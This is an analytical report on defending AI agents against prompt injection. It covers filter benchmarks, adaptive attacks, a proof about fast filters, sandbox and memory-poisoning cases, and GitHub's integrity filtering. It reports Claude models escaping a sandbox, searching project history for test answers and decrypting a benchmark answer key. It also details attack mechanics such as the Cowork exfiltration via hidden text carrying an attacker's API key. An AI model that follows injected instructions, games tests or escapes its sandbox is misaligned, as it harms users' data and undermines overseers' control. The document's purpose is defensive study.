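- AgentDojo sometimes overwrites information that the task requires, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. In one task it also fails an agent that sends the right message and then an extra one. After the researchers corrected such faults, undefended GPT-4o completed 72% of its tasks under one attack instead of 61%.
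- Agent Security Bench gives the agent the attacker's tools even when the agent hasn't chosen them. When the researchers stopped this, the attack success rate without any defence fell from 74% to 9%.
- InjecAgent doesn't measure useful work, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

These faults also affect the results for CommandSans, which Das and colleagues tested on all three benchmarks.

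Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked their own filter in three stages, using AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They started with a standard attack. Where it failed, they tried prepared texts that relied on deception instead of obvious commands. Where those failed, a language model with information about the defence revised the attack up to ten times, using feedback on what the defence had caught. For comparison, they did the same to PromptArmor, a rival defence in which a language model identifies the injected text and a program deletes it.

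| Defence | Standard attack | Added by deceptive texts | Added by adaptive attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8% | 64% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30% |

The Sanitizer's failure rate rose from 0% to 30% although the filter hadn't changed. PromptArmor failed mostly on texts that the researchers had prepared in advance, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to study it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the Sanitizer robust because beating it took much more effort. But the attacking model stopped after ten rounds, and an attacker who kept trying might have succeeded more often.

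Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence they target, have defeated most published defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one study in which they overcame all eight defences tested and another in which they succeeded over 90% of the time against twelve. According to the paper, attackers benefit from access to the model's internals or the filter's decisions. An attacker who plants instructions in a README normally has neither for a stranger's agent, but if the agent is a commercial product, the attacker can install a copy and practise on it.

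### How much repeated attempts help

Repeated attempts help even an attacker who learns little from each failure. As a rough guide, Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% on one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The reported figure is lower, even though the attackers could adapt, which should have made later attempts more successful.

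One likely explanation is that a few of the test scenarios are much easier to attack than the rest. Suppose attacks can work in only 8% of scenarios, and each attempt there succeeds 1.25% of the time. The average success rate across all scenarios is then 0.1% for a single attempt, but only 5.7% after 100 attempts, because attacks never work in the other 92%. In the vulnerable scenarios, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 72% of the time, so an agent there would be in far more danger than average.

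The figures for Opus 4.7 alone are weak evidence for this, because "roughly 0.1%" may be rounded, and a true rate of 0.057% would give about 5.5% after 100 independent attempts. But Anthropic's other models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model, and VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. For newer models, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model.

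| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 4.8 is easier to attack than Opus 4.7. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark used for the last two rows replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost stopped failing. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and government AI institutes in the UK and the US.

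None of these figures measures the effect of a separate filter. Anthropic attributes the Opus 4.7 result to its model-layer defences, which include training, system prompts and classifiers. There is little evidence on how many of the remaining attacks an added filter would stop. In the Opus 4.6 test, Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so they stopped roughly a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

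How much a filter could help also depends on the model. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A filter could stop many more successful attacks on the last two, provided it detects attacks that the model doesn't.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result for Opus 5 as a browser agent, with no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. This is progress, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a success rate of about 2%. A perfect score in one setting is also weak evidence of safety in another. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it used a graphical interface.

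An operator may never learn how many attacks got through. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An attack can also persist across sessions if the injected text gets into the agent's saved memory, which the harness loads at the start of each one. Although filters miss some attacks, Anthropic expects classifiers that check this text at startup to become more common.

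### A proof about fast filters

There is a mathematical limit on what some filters can do, although better training might eventually make a filter hard to fool. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for certain models no fast filter works. They focus on jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, but a filter for tool results has a similar job because it also has to judge text before a slower and more capable model reads it.

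The proof makes three main assumptions. First, the filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's internals. Second, the filter lets ordinary prompts through, and these are too varied for it to keep a list of them. Third, time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

The best-known time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. Its creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and publishes n with a starting number r. To solve the puzzle, one squares r again and again, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The solution is:

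r^(2ᵗ) mod n

If n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings modulo 77 give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator, who knows that 77 is 7 × 11, can instead divide 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder, 4, and calculate the solution as 2⁴, or 16. Cryptographers believe that when the primes are very large, anyone who doesn't know them has to do the squarings one after another.

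In their proof, Ball and colleagues lock a harmful request behind such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks like any other. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. They conclude that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that the model obeys the harmful prompts and no filter much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones.

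The theorem proves only that "there is a model" open to this attack. The researchers construct that model themselves. It checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle, and they admit that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to this attack.

In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that a filter imposed by an outside body has to work with every model, so a single model that defeats it is enough to show that it fails. This is a good argument against a regulator who wants to certify one filter for all models, but it has less force against a developer who needs a filter for one particular model that nobody has built to look for puzzles.

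The theorem assumes that a filter is weaker than the model it protects. This is realistic for CommandSans, which is far smaller than the models it guards. The assumption doesn't hold for the Sanitizer, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the filter and the agent. The Sanitizer still let 30% of the staged attacks through, because it treated their text as legitimate rather than because it lacked computing time.

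Ball and colleagues extend the proof to filters that edit prompts, but only if a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text, can survive the edits. If a program reduces a stranger's bug report to "low", "medium" or "high", hardly any of the original text is left to carry a watermark. The proof also seems not to cover source-based filters, which judge text by its author rather than its wording.

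The theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't establish how many real attacks will get past a filter, and a detector that catches 99% of them is consistent with it. The published version's conclusion that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability goes further than the proof, which shows that a much weaker filter can fail but not that a stronger one would succeed. A developer can reasonably conclude from the proof that no filter much weaker than the model will ever come with a general guarantee.

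### Requests that look ordinary

Rewording can disguise a suspicious demand, but some demands look ordinary without it. In Anthropic's exercise of February 2026, a deceived employee gave Claude Code setup steps that led to the theft of credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so they don't show how often such prompts work in general. Even so, 96% is far above the rates that Anthropic reports for injections in tool results.

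To stop this attack, a filter would have to detect that the employee hadn't written the steps and didn't understand them. A harness could perhaps record which text the user pasted and warn them if the text mentions credentials. But developers paste setup instructions all the time, and this employee believed the request was genuine. Claude Code's users approve most permission requests, so the employee might well have dismissed the warning.

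OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) says that the most effective real injections in outside content now resemble social engineering. Its example is an email, reported by outside security researchers in 2025, that looks like routine correspondence about a staff reorganisation. The attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to do thorough research on the day's emails about a process for new employees.

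Many security specialists recommend "AI firewalling", in which a program between the agent and the outside world classifies incoming text as malicious or normal. OpenAI says such programs don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In the README example, a program that reads only the file can flag the request to upload `.env` as suspicious, but it can't check whether the project has a validation service.

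OpenAI recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, so the company's software limits refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. The software also flags likely phishing emails, which is a kind of filter. OpenAI's own protections, listed in *Understanding prompt injections*, also include systems that scan for injections and block them. OpenAI therefore objects to relying on a filter, but it doesn't advise developers to do without one. It gives no figures for how often AI firewalls miss these attacks, so its claim about them rests on its own experience and one example.

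### Comparing the text with the user's task

One answer to OpenAI is to give the filter some of the missing context, starting with the user's task. If the user wants a summary of a meeting, a request for bank statements is clearly out of place, however politely the attacker words it.

The Sanitizer works this way, since it receives the task along with each tool result. It did far better than PromptArmor against the deceptive texts, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute this to its rewriting the whole result and explaining what it removed. They didn't test it without the user's task, so their results don't show how much the comparison helped.

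The comparison should work best for narrow tasks. If the user asks when a flight leaves, the agent has no reason to send anything to anyone. If the user asks the agent to repair a build, almost any command could be relevant, and the attacker can describe the upload as a step in the repair. The attack on ChatGPT also fitted a broad request. OpenAI advises users to give specific instructions, because broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. Specific instructions would also help a filter, but people often use an agent because they don't know which steps the work will take.

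The Minimizer applies the comparison to outgoing data, which is easier to judge. A program may not be able to tell whether a README can be trusted, but it can reasonably conclude that repairing a build doesn't require sending passwords to a stranger. On AgentDojo, the Minimizer reduced the attack success rate by about two thirds, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 83% to 70%. In the README example, it might remove the passwords if they appeared in the tool call. But if a single shell command reads `.env` and uploads it, the call contains only the file's name, so the Minimizer would have to work out what the command does.

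Knowing the user's task doesn't help a filter detect an attack when the task itself is the attack. In Anthropic's exercise, the upload was one of the steps the user had asked for, so it matched the task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues assume that the user's task is trustworthy, as most defences against indirect injection do. They warn that developers may rely too heavily on a defence without understanding the conditions it needs.

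### Harm without hostile text

Anthropic names three sources of risk from agents: outside attackers, the user, and the model itself. A filter that looks for injected instructions mainly addresses the first. A careless user can ask for a destructive command without understanding what it does, and that request contains no injection for the filter to detect.

A model can also misbehave when everyone involved is honest. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key.

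When the harmful plan comes from the model, removing hostile text from the prompt wouldn't prevent it. Anthropic says more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. As models improve, injections may therefore become less of a problem while this kind of failure remains.

Text written in good faith can have the same effect if it is out of date. Suppose the README includes an instruction to reset the database before each build, written when the project had only test data. If the database now holds real customer records, an agent that follows the instruction will delete them. A sanitiser that removed every instruction might prevent this, but it would also remove the steps the agent needs for the repair.

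## Harm that a sandbox does not prevent

A sandbox has to permit every action the task needs, and a prompt-injected agent can do harm using only those actions. This is the main argument for adding a filter. An SC Media article by a practitioner at the security company Sophos describes the simplest case, in which an agent that legitimately holds secrets and has internet access can leak them from inside a sandbox.

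### A file upload that the sandbox allowed

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which describes an attack on it. (The company shares its name with the PromptArmor defence in the AgentDojo tests.) Cowork's virtual machine could reach only a few internet addresses, including Anthropic's API.

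1. The user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates.
2. The user uploads a Word document found online. It looks like a Skill, a file of instructions that teaches Claude a task, but it also contains hidden text in 1-point white letters on a white background.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the Skill, so Claude reads the document, including the hidden text.
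4. The hidden text tells Claude to upload the largest file to Anthropic's file storage service with an API key that the text supplies. The key is the attacker's, so the file goes to the attacker's account.

Cowork never asked the user for approval. The stolen file included financial figures and parts of social security numbers. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, but Opus 4.5, a larger model, also uploaded customer records when a user gave it a malicious guide to integrating a new tool.

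The sandbox worked as designed, because the address was on its approved list. Anthropic concluded that approving an address also approves every function available there. Anthropic's API accepts uploads to any customer's account, so approving its address had in effect allowed uploads to strangers' accounts.

### Whether a filter would have caught the file

PromptArmor didn't test any filters on the document, so we have to infer the likely results from the rule behind each of the five operations.

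Normalising characters would have changed nothing, because the hidden text used ordinary letters. But a Word file records the size and colour of its text, so a separate check could have found the white 1-point letters before Claude extracted the words. An attacker could avoid that check by putting the instruction in normal type halfway through a long document.

Redaction might have stopped the attack by accident. A program that replaces anything in the format of an Anthropic API key would also have replaced the attacker's key, and the upload would have failed. But if the program restored real values before running a command, it would have restored the attacker's key too. The attacker could also have split the key in two and asked Claude to join the halves.

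A detector had a reasonable chance of catching this attack, because a Skill for analysing property has no obvious reason to upload the user's largest file using a key that the Skill supplies. But legitimate Skills also consist of instructions, so a detector that flags instructions in general would block many of them. A filter that removes instructions would do even more damage to them. Claude read the document through a tool, so CommandSans would have treated the text as a tool result and deleted the attack along with the rest of the Skill.

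The result of filtering by source depends on whether the program records who uploaded a document or who wrote it. In this case, the user uploaded a document written by a stranger. A filter that allows everything the user uploads would have let it through, while one that checks the author would have withheld it, along with every other Skill the user found online.

### The repair

Anthropic's fix is a proxy that rejects API requests without the session's own token. It doesn't examine the document, so an upload with the attacker's key fails however the attacker words the instruction. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's.

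For this attack, the repair is clearly better than any of the five operations. But it protects only one address, which belongs to the company that built the sandbox. A sandbox that also allows a public storage service where anyone can open an account needs a similar rule for that service.

The repair also came late. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it. A detector could have caught some attacks in the meantime. It would have been less reliable than the repair, but it wouldn't have required anyone to know which approved address was dangerous.

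### Malicious code in the workspace

Programs outside the sandbox read the files that a coding agent writes in the workspace, and some run them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the boundaries of the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In one, Cursor's agent modified a copy of the Python interpreter in the project folder, and an extension running outside the sandbox later ran the modified copy.

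Claude Code had a similar flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) explains that Claude Code's Linux sandbox didn't protect one of the project's settings files if the file was missing at startup. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add commands that would run with the user's full privileges when Claude Code restarted. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* records that version 2.1.2 fixed this.

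These are researchers' findings rather than known thefts. Most can be fixed by protecting more files or restricting the programs that run them. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google left its two unpatched because it considered them hard to exploit. They depend on a developer trusting a poisoned project, which the developer in the README example has already done.

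Protecting settings files doesn't help if the malicious code is in the program the user asked for. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted a rule in a project's instruction file that every new Python file must begin with lines that read the user's private SSH key and print it, supposedly for a licence audit. They then asked the agent for an ordinary search algorithm. Claude Haiku 4.5 added the lines in 8 of 10 trials and GPT-5.2 in 3, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did.

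The stronger models did worse when the request looked more ordinary. Another planted note contained a request to install an old version of a software library that has known security flaws in that version. Opus 4.7 installed it in 9 of 10 trials and GPT-5.5 in 8. A sandbox that allows package downloads would allow this one too.

Vaguer instructions seem to do much less harm. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested instruction files that presented leaving out safety checks as good engineering. Three agents attempted 36 programming tasks with and without these files. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, in no consistent direction. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one of the two versions was secure, and in 15 of those it was the version written without the file. Each agent attempted each task only once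 per condition, so the study could have missed a small effect.

A filter might not have done much to stop these files. They don't contain words such as "security" and "attack", so a keyword search for them would find nothing. They are also instruction files, which a harness normally loads as trusted guidance.

### False answers

An agent can do harm just by giving a bad answer, as when a recruiter's system follows an instruction in a CV to approve the candidate. NVIDIA excludes manipulated output from its sandbox guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility.

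Gadgil and colleagues also tested this kind of harm. They added a rule to a file of general preferences, telling the agent to recommend an Amex credit card in reply to any question about money, and then asked how to manage everyday spending. GPT-5.5 recommended the card in all 10 trials, GPT-5.2 in 4, Haiku 4.5 in 1 and Opus 4.7 in none. GPT-5.5 had refused every time to copy the SSH key, so a model that refuses to steal credentials may still follow an instruction to advertise when it appears among the user's preferences.

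Companies are already trying to influence the later answers of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) searched 60 days of email traffic for links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, and found 50 prompts from 31 companies written for this purpose. Typically, the link is behind a button for summarising a page, but the prompt also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

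Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It says the effect varied between assistants, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own Copilot. These prompts would get past a filter that checks only tool results, because they arrive as the user's own message. Microsoft suggests searching links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". That makes sense for links from strangers, but applying the same rule to everything a user types would also catch honest requests to remember something.

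### Instructions that return from memory

Those companies targeted the assistant's memory because an instruction saved there can affect many later sessions. For example, an email might claim that the user wants every invoice copied to an outside address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the claim as a preference may also leak every later invoice, even after the email is no longer in the prompt.

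*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna a series of office tasks, each in a new session. After each session, a memory system saved potentially useful information, and before the next session it retrieved whatever seemed relevant. The researchers added an attack to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. They also used a second model to refine the attack against each of five memory systems.

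| Memory system | Standard attack: runs affected in later sessions | Refined attack: success in the first session | Refined attack: runs affected in later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 19% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 4% | 30% |
| Letta | 17% | 26% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| Memora | 39% | 25% | 67% |

With Graphiti, the refined attack worked immediately in only 4% of runs but took effect later in 30%, partly because a run averaged about nine sessions, which gave the attack several more chances. Even so, an agent that seems to have ignored an injection may have saved it to memory. Most tests of filters and models stop at the end of one session, so many of these runs would pass.

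Real users' memories are fuller, which weakens the attack. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks came from four different fields, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. It affected no later tasks with Letta, but with Memora it affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

An agent can also recognise an attack and leave it in place. Gadgil and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 usually told the user about the credit card rule and recommended deleting it, but didn't delete it. In 9 of 10 trials, the rule was still there after three sessions, and a weaker model might read it next. GPT-5.2 never installed the flawed library, but it copied the instruction into `AGENTS.md`, which Codex loads at the start of every session.

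However, Gadgil and colleagues planted their text directly in the files, and report that early attempts to use outside content to make the agents write it there didn't easily succeed. The systems in MemoryDojo save material automatically after each session, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the agent to write anything.

Few sandbox rules stop a hostile email from planting an instruction in an agent's memory, because saving and reading memory are permitted actions. A filter on tool results could remove the instruction before the agent saves it. Checking the memory later is harder, since some systems rewrite what they store. The email may become a short note that the user likes invoices copied to a certain address, with no sign that a stranger wrote it. A filter that checks sources would then work only if the memory system had recorded the author.

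### What a filter adds, in numbers

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 hostile texts and follows 1% of them, or 10. If the sandbox blocks 95% of the resulting harm, 0.5 incidents remain on average. A filter that removes 80% of the hostile texts, including 80% of those the model would follow, reduces this to 0.1. In general:

expected incidents = N × m × (1 − d) × (1 − s)

N is the number of hostile texts, m is the share the model would follow, d is the share of those that the filter removes, and s is the share of the harm that the sandbox blocks.

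The value of d can be far lower than the filter's overall score. A filter could remove 800 of the 1,000 texts but catch only 2 of the 10 that would fool the model. The model would have ignored the other 798 anyway. The value of d is then 20%, and 0.4 incidents remain. Both filters would score 80% on a test that counts only how many hostile texts each one removes.

| Defence | Texts that still fool the model | Incidents if the sandbox blocks 95% of the harm | Incidents if every attack uses only permitted actions |
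|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox alone | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Sandbox and a filter with d = 80% | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Sandbox and a filter with d = 20% | 8 | 0.4 | 8 |

All these figures are invented, and the 95%, an average over many kinds of attack, is as uncertain as the rest. Against an attacker who knows the sandbox's rules, as in the Cowork case, s may be close to zero. The last column shows that even a poor filter prevents far more harm in that case.

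### Why the model and the filter may fail on the same text

d is likely to be lower than the filter's overall score, which it would equal if the filter's mistakes were unrelated to the model's. A text that fools the model usually looks like something an honest author would write, which also makes it hard for a filter to recognise. Developers may train both on the same published attacks, so both may be weak against a new kind. An attacker who can install the product will also keep only the texts that get past both the filter and the model.

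There is some indirect evidence that attacks that fool an agent may also fool a filter. The attacks that Yang and colleagues refined against GPT-5.6 Luna also strongly affected three other models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the makers of GLM. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that the same attack texts could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all save false memories. Both studies compare agents only with other agents, but many filters are also language models.

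Santos de Moura and colleagues found that wording also affects whether a model flags an attack. They wrote a moderate and a forceful version of each instruction file. DeepSeek's model flagged the forceful version as an attack in a third of its sessions, but never flagged the moderate one. Neither version had a consistent effect on the code, so an attacker would gain nothing measurable from the forceful wording.

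Some filters could instead catch a larger share of the attacks that would succeed than of those that would fail. *Hidden in Memory* found that, in the models that were vulnerable to attacks, attention to the hostile text was higher when an attack succeeded than when it failed. PISanitizer looks for text that receives a lot of attention, so it might be one of these filters. To find out, researchers would have to report a filter's results separately for the attacks that work on the undefended agent, which few do.

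### Narrower permissions instead of a filter

Someone who distrusts filters can reply that overly broad permissions cause all this harm. The Cowork case supports this view, because Anthropic fixed the flaw by narrowing what the agent could do at one address. So does NVIDIA's rule that no agent may change its own configuration files, even in the workspace and with the user's approval. Both rules interfere with little work, since few tasks involve uploading to a stranger's account or rewriting the agent's settings. Cowork can also mount a folder so that the agent may edit files but not delete them, and many office tasks don't require deleting files.

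Other restrictions are much more burdensome. SC Media cites the Agents Rule of Two, which says an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted text, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. The build repair in the README example involves all three, because the agent has to read the README, look for a missing setting in `.env` and download the libraries the build needs. A developer can block one of these and allow exceptions, for instance by approving each download, but then has to judge every request. According to the SC Media article, pilot projects have failed because companies restricted their agents until they were useless.

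Narrowing an agent's permissions prevents harm only when the harm requires an action that the task doesn't. An agent allowed to write software can also write flawed software, and one allowed to recommend credit cards can recommend the wrong one. A developer can switch off the agent's memory, but the user then has to explain the same preferences in every session. For these harms, the remaining options are to check the agent's work afterwards or control what it reads beforehand.

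## Where to place a filter and what it costs

A filter's position determines what information it can use to assess a text. A bug report that an agent fetches from the web passes through four places where a filter could run before the report reaches the model: the service that stores the report, the sandbox's network proxy, the harness, and the model provider's servers.

### Four places for a filter

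The service that supplies the content has the best record of where that content came from. GitHub, for example, records who wrote each comment and whether they belong to the project. The service also controls who can read each item. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises advice by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend filtering results by the user's permissions before the results reach the model. This limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but an attacker's email in the user's inbox still gets through.

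A network proxy has to decrypt traffic before it can check any text, and it normally has no record of who wrote that text. It can identify the author if it can parse a particular service's replies. GitHub's filter for agents can run as this kind of proxy. According to pkg.go.dev's *gh aw mcpg*, it matches requests to GitHub against about 25 known patterns and applies its author rules to the replies. Someone would have to write similar rules for every other service.

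The harness receives each tool result once, in readable form, along with the user's request and the tool call that produced it. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a filter placed near this point to scan every call and reply between an agent and its MCP servers. A gateway like this doesn't cover tools that bypass it, such as a built-in file reader.

The model provider receives the whole prompt and can also examine the model's internal activity while the model processes it, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. Anthropic lists probes, which are programs that read this activity, among its defences. Ball and colleagues' proof about fast filters covers only filters without this access, so it doesn't rule out a good probe. But by this stage the text has left the user's machine, so a filter here can't keep secrets from the provider.

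| Place | What the filter receives | Author of the text | User's task | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content service | Its own items only | Yes | No | The service, or a customer if the service makes it a setting |
| Network proxy | Traffic it can decrypt | Only for services it has rules for | Only if it reads the model requests | Whoever runs the sandbox |
| Harness | Each tool result, with its tool call | Only if the tool supplies it | Yes | The developer, and often the user |
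| Model provider | The whole prompt, and the model's internal activity | No, only role labels | Yes | The provider |

No single place gives a filter all the information it could use. The harness is the best default because it has the task and can query the service for the author.

### How GitHub cleans text and checks its author

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents as automated jobs in software projects, such as sorting bug reports or updating documentation. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the agent runs in a container behind a firewall and reads GitHub's data through a separate gateway. A program cleans some of the text, and the gateway withholds items by certain authors.

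The cleaning applies to the text of the issue, pull request or comment that starts a workflow. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists these changes:

- It neutralises user names and phrases such as "fixes #123", so that repeating them doesn't notify people or link issues.
- It turns HTML tags into text in parentheses, so `<script>` becomes `(script)`.
- It replaces web addresses with `(redacted)` unless they use HTTPS and belong to an allowed domain.
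- It normalises Unicode characters and removes codes that control a terminal.
- It cuts off text beyond 0.5 MB or 65,000 lines.

None of these steps removes an instruction in plain English. Redacting addresses could still stop some thefts, because an agent can't upload a file to an address it never receives. The list of allowed domains in the workflow's network settings controls both which addresses the agent can read and which it can contact. An attacker could avoid redaction by spelling out an address in words, but the firewall would still block the connection.

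Integrity filtering, the check on authors, replaced a simpler "lockdown" setting on 19 March 2026, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026). GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that GitHub didn't rely on wording alone because maintainers would have to keep adjusting the filter as attackers reworded their instructions. The gateway instead gives every item one of five levels:

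| Level | Items at this level |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items by the project's owners, members and collaborators, items by trusted bots, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Items by outside contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Items by people with no history in the project |
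| Blocked | Items by users on a blocklist |

The workflow's author chooses a minimum level, and the gateway removes anything below it. By default, GitHub applies a minimum of "approved" to public repositories and no minimum to private ones.

Suppose a stranger reports a bug in a public project. The report's level starts at "none", so the gateway withholds it by default. If a maintainer reads the report and adds an approval label, its level rises to "approved" and the agent can read it. A refusal label returns it to "none", even if the approval label remains. No label can raise the level of a report by a blocked user. GitHub's reference doesn't describe what happens if the stranger edits the report after approval, which an attacker could try to exploit.

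The gateway logs each item it withholds, but the agent receives a shorter list with no sign that anything is missing. If twelve people report the same crash and ten of them are strangers, the agent reads only two reports and may treat the crash as minor.

Agents that sort new reports therefore need a lower minimum. GitHub's *Example* recommends "unapproved" for them and says they see all incoming content. But the guide's table shows that this setting still excludes people with no previous relationship to the project, who may be reporting a bug for the first time. The guide's better safeguard is to let the sorting agent add labels and comments but not change code. Agents that change code keep the stricter minimum.

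### When a trusted author quotes a stranger

The levels apply to whole items. Under GitHub's rules, a maintainer's comment is approved, apparently including anything it quotes, though the documentation doesn't mention quotations. If a maintainer quotes a stranger's hostile instruction to ask whether anyone else has seen it, the gateway withholds the original but passes the copy. Similarly, if a maintainer merges a stranger's README change without noticing a hostile sentence in it, that sentence gets the highest level. GitHub Next acknowledges a related limit, that comments from a maintainer's compromised account stay approved.

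Software can also pass on a stranger's words. GitHub counts its own automation account as approved, so if the sorting agent posts under that account and repeats part of a hostile report, a stricter agent may treat the comment as trusted. Anthropic warns of the same problem with sub-agents, which read outside material and return a short result to the main agent. This can keep hostile text away from the main agent, but if the harness treats the result as trusted because its own sub-agent wrote it, an attacker gains a new way to reach the main agent.

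Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels that persist when software copies or summarises text. Anything an agent derives from untrusted text stays untrusted, including a sub-agent's summary of a hostile page. The label doesn't carry over when a person pastes the text into a new comment, because the comment gets its own label. Microsoft and GitHub use a simpler scheme than the five levels for GitHub content, treating files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private ones as trusted. A hostile instruction quoted in a public issue therefore stays untrusted, as does a maintainer's honest issue, but the same instruction quoted in a private repository becomes trusted.

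A stranger's text can lead an agent to publish private data. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the security company Noma Labs demonstrated this on GitHub's agents by posting an issue that seemed to come from a vice president of sales. The issue included a question about a README in a private repository, and the agent published the file's contents in a public comment. The article doesn't give the workflow's integrity level, so the attack may have got past the filter, or the workflow may have been set to allow issues from strangers. In either case, integrity filtering doesn't control where private text may go. GitHub Next says the system tracks the movement of private text but doesn't yet block it.

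### How Gemini and Claude scan what they read

Google and Anthropic both combine isolation with classifiers that check the text itself. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a user who asks why last month's electricity bill was $389. To answer, Gemini browses the utility's website, runs code in a small virtual machine in Google's cloud, and reads old bills in the user's email. A fake promotional email among them could hide instructions to send private details to an outside link.

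Gemini has three chances to stop this:

1. Classifiers scan the email before it reaches the planner, the model that chooses the next step.
2. If they miss the instructions, checks in the model are meant to make it treat the email as information.
3. If those fail as well, fixed rules outside the model limit which links Gemini can open or send data to.

Google says it needs the fixed rules because no detector catches every injection. It doesn't say whether the classifiers look for invisible characters, which it declined to remove from Gemini in 2025. It also doesn't describe a way for users to switch the classifiers off.

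Separate programs check Gemini's actions. One examines commands and file edits before they run. Another compares each important action on a website with the user's original request and the steps so far, and asks for confirmation even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site. These programs can catch actions caused by a missed injection, and mistakes the model makes without one.

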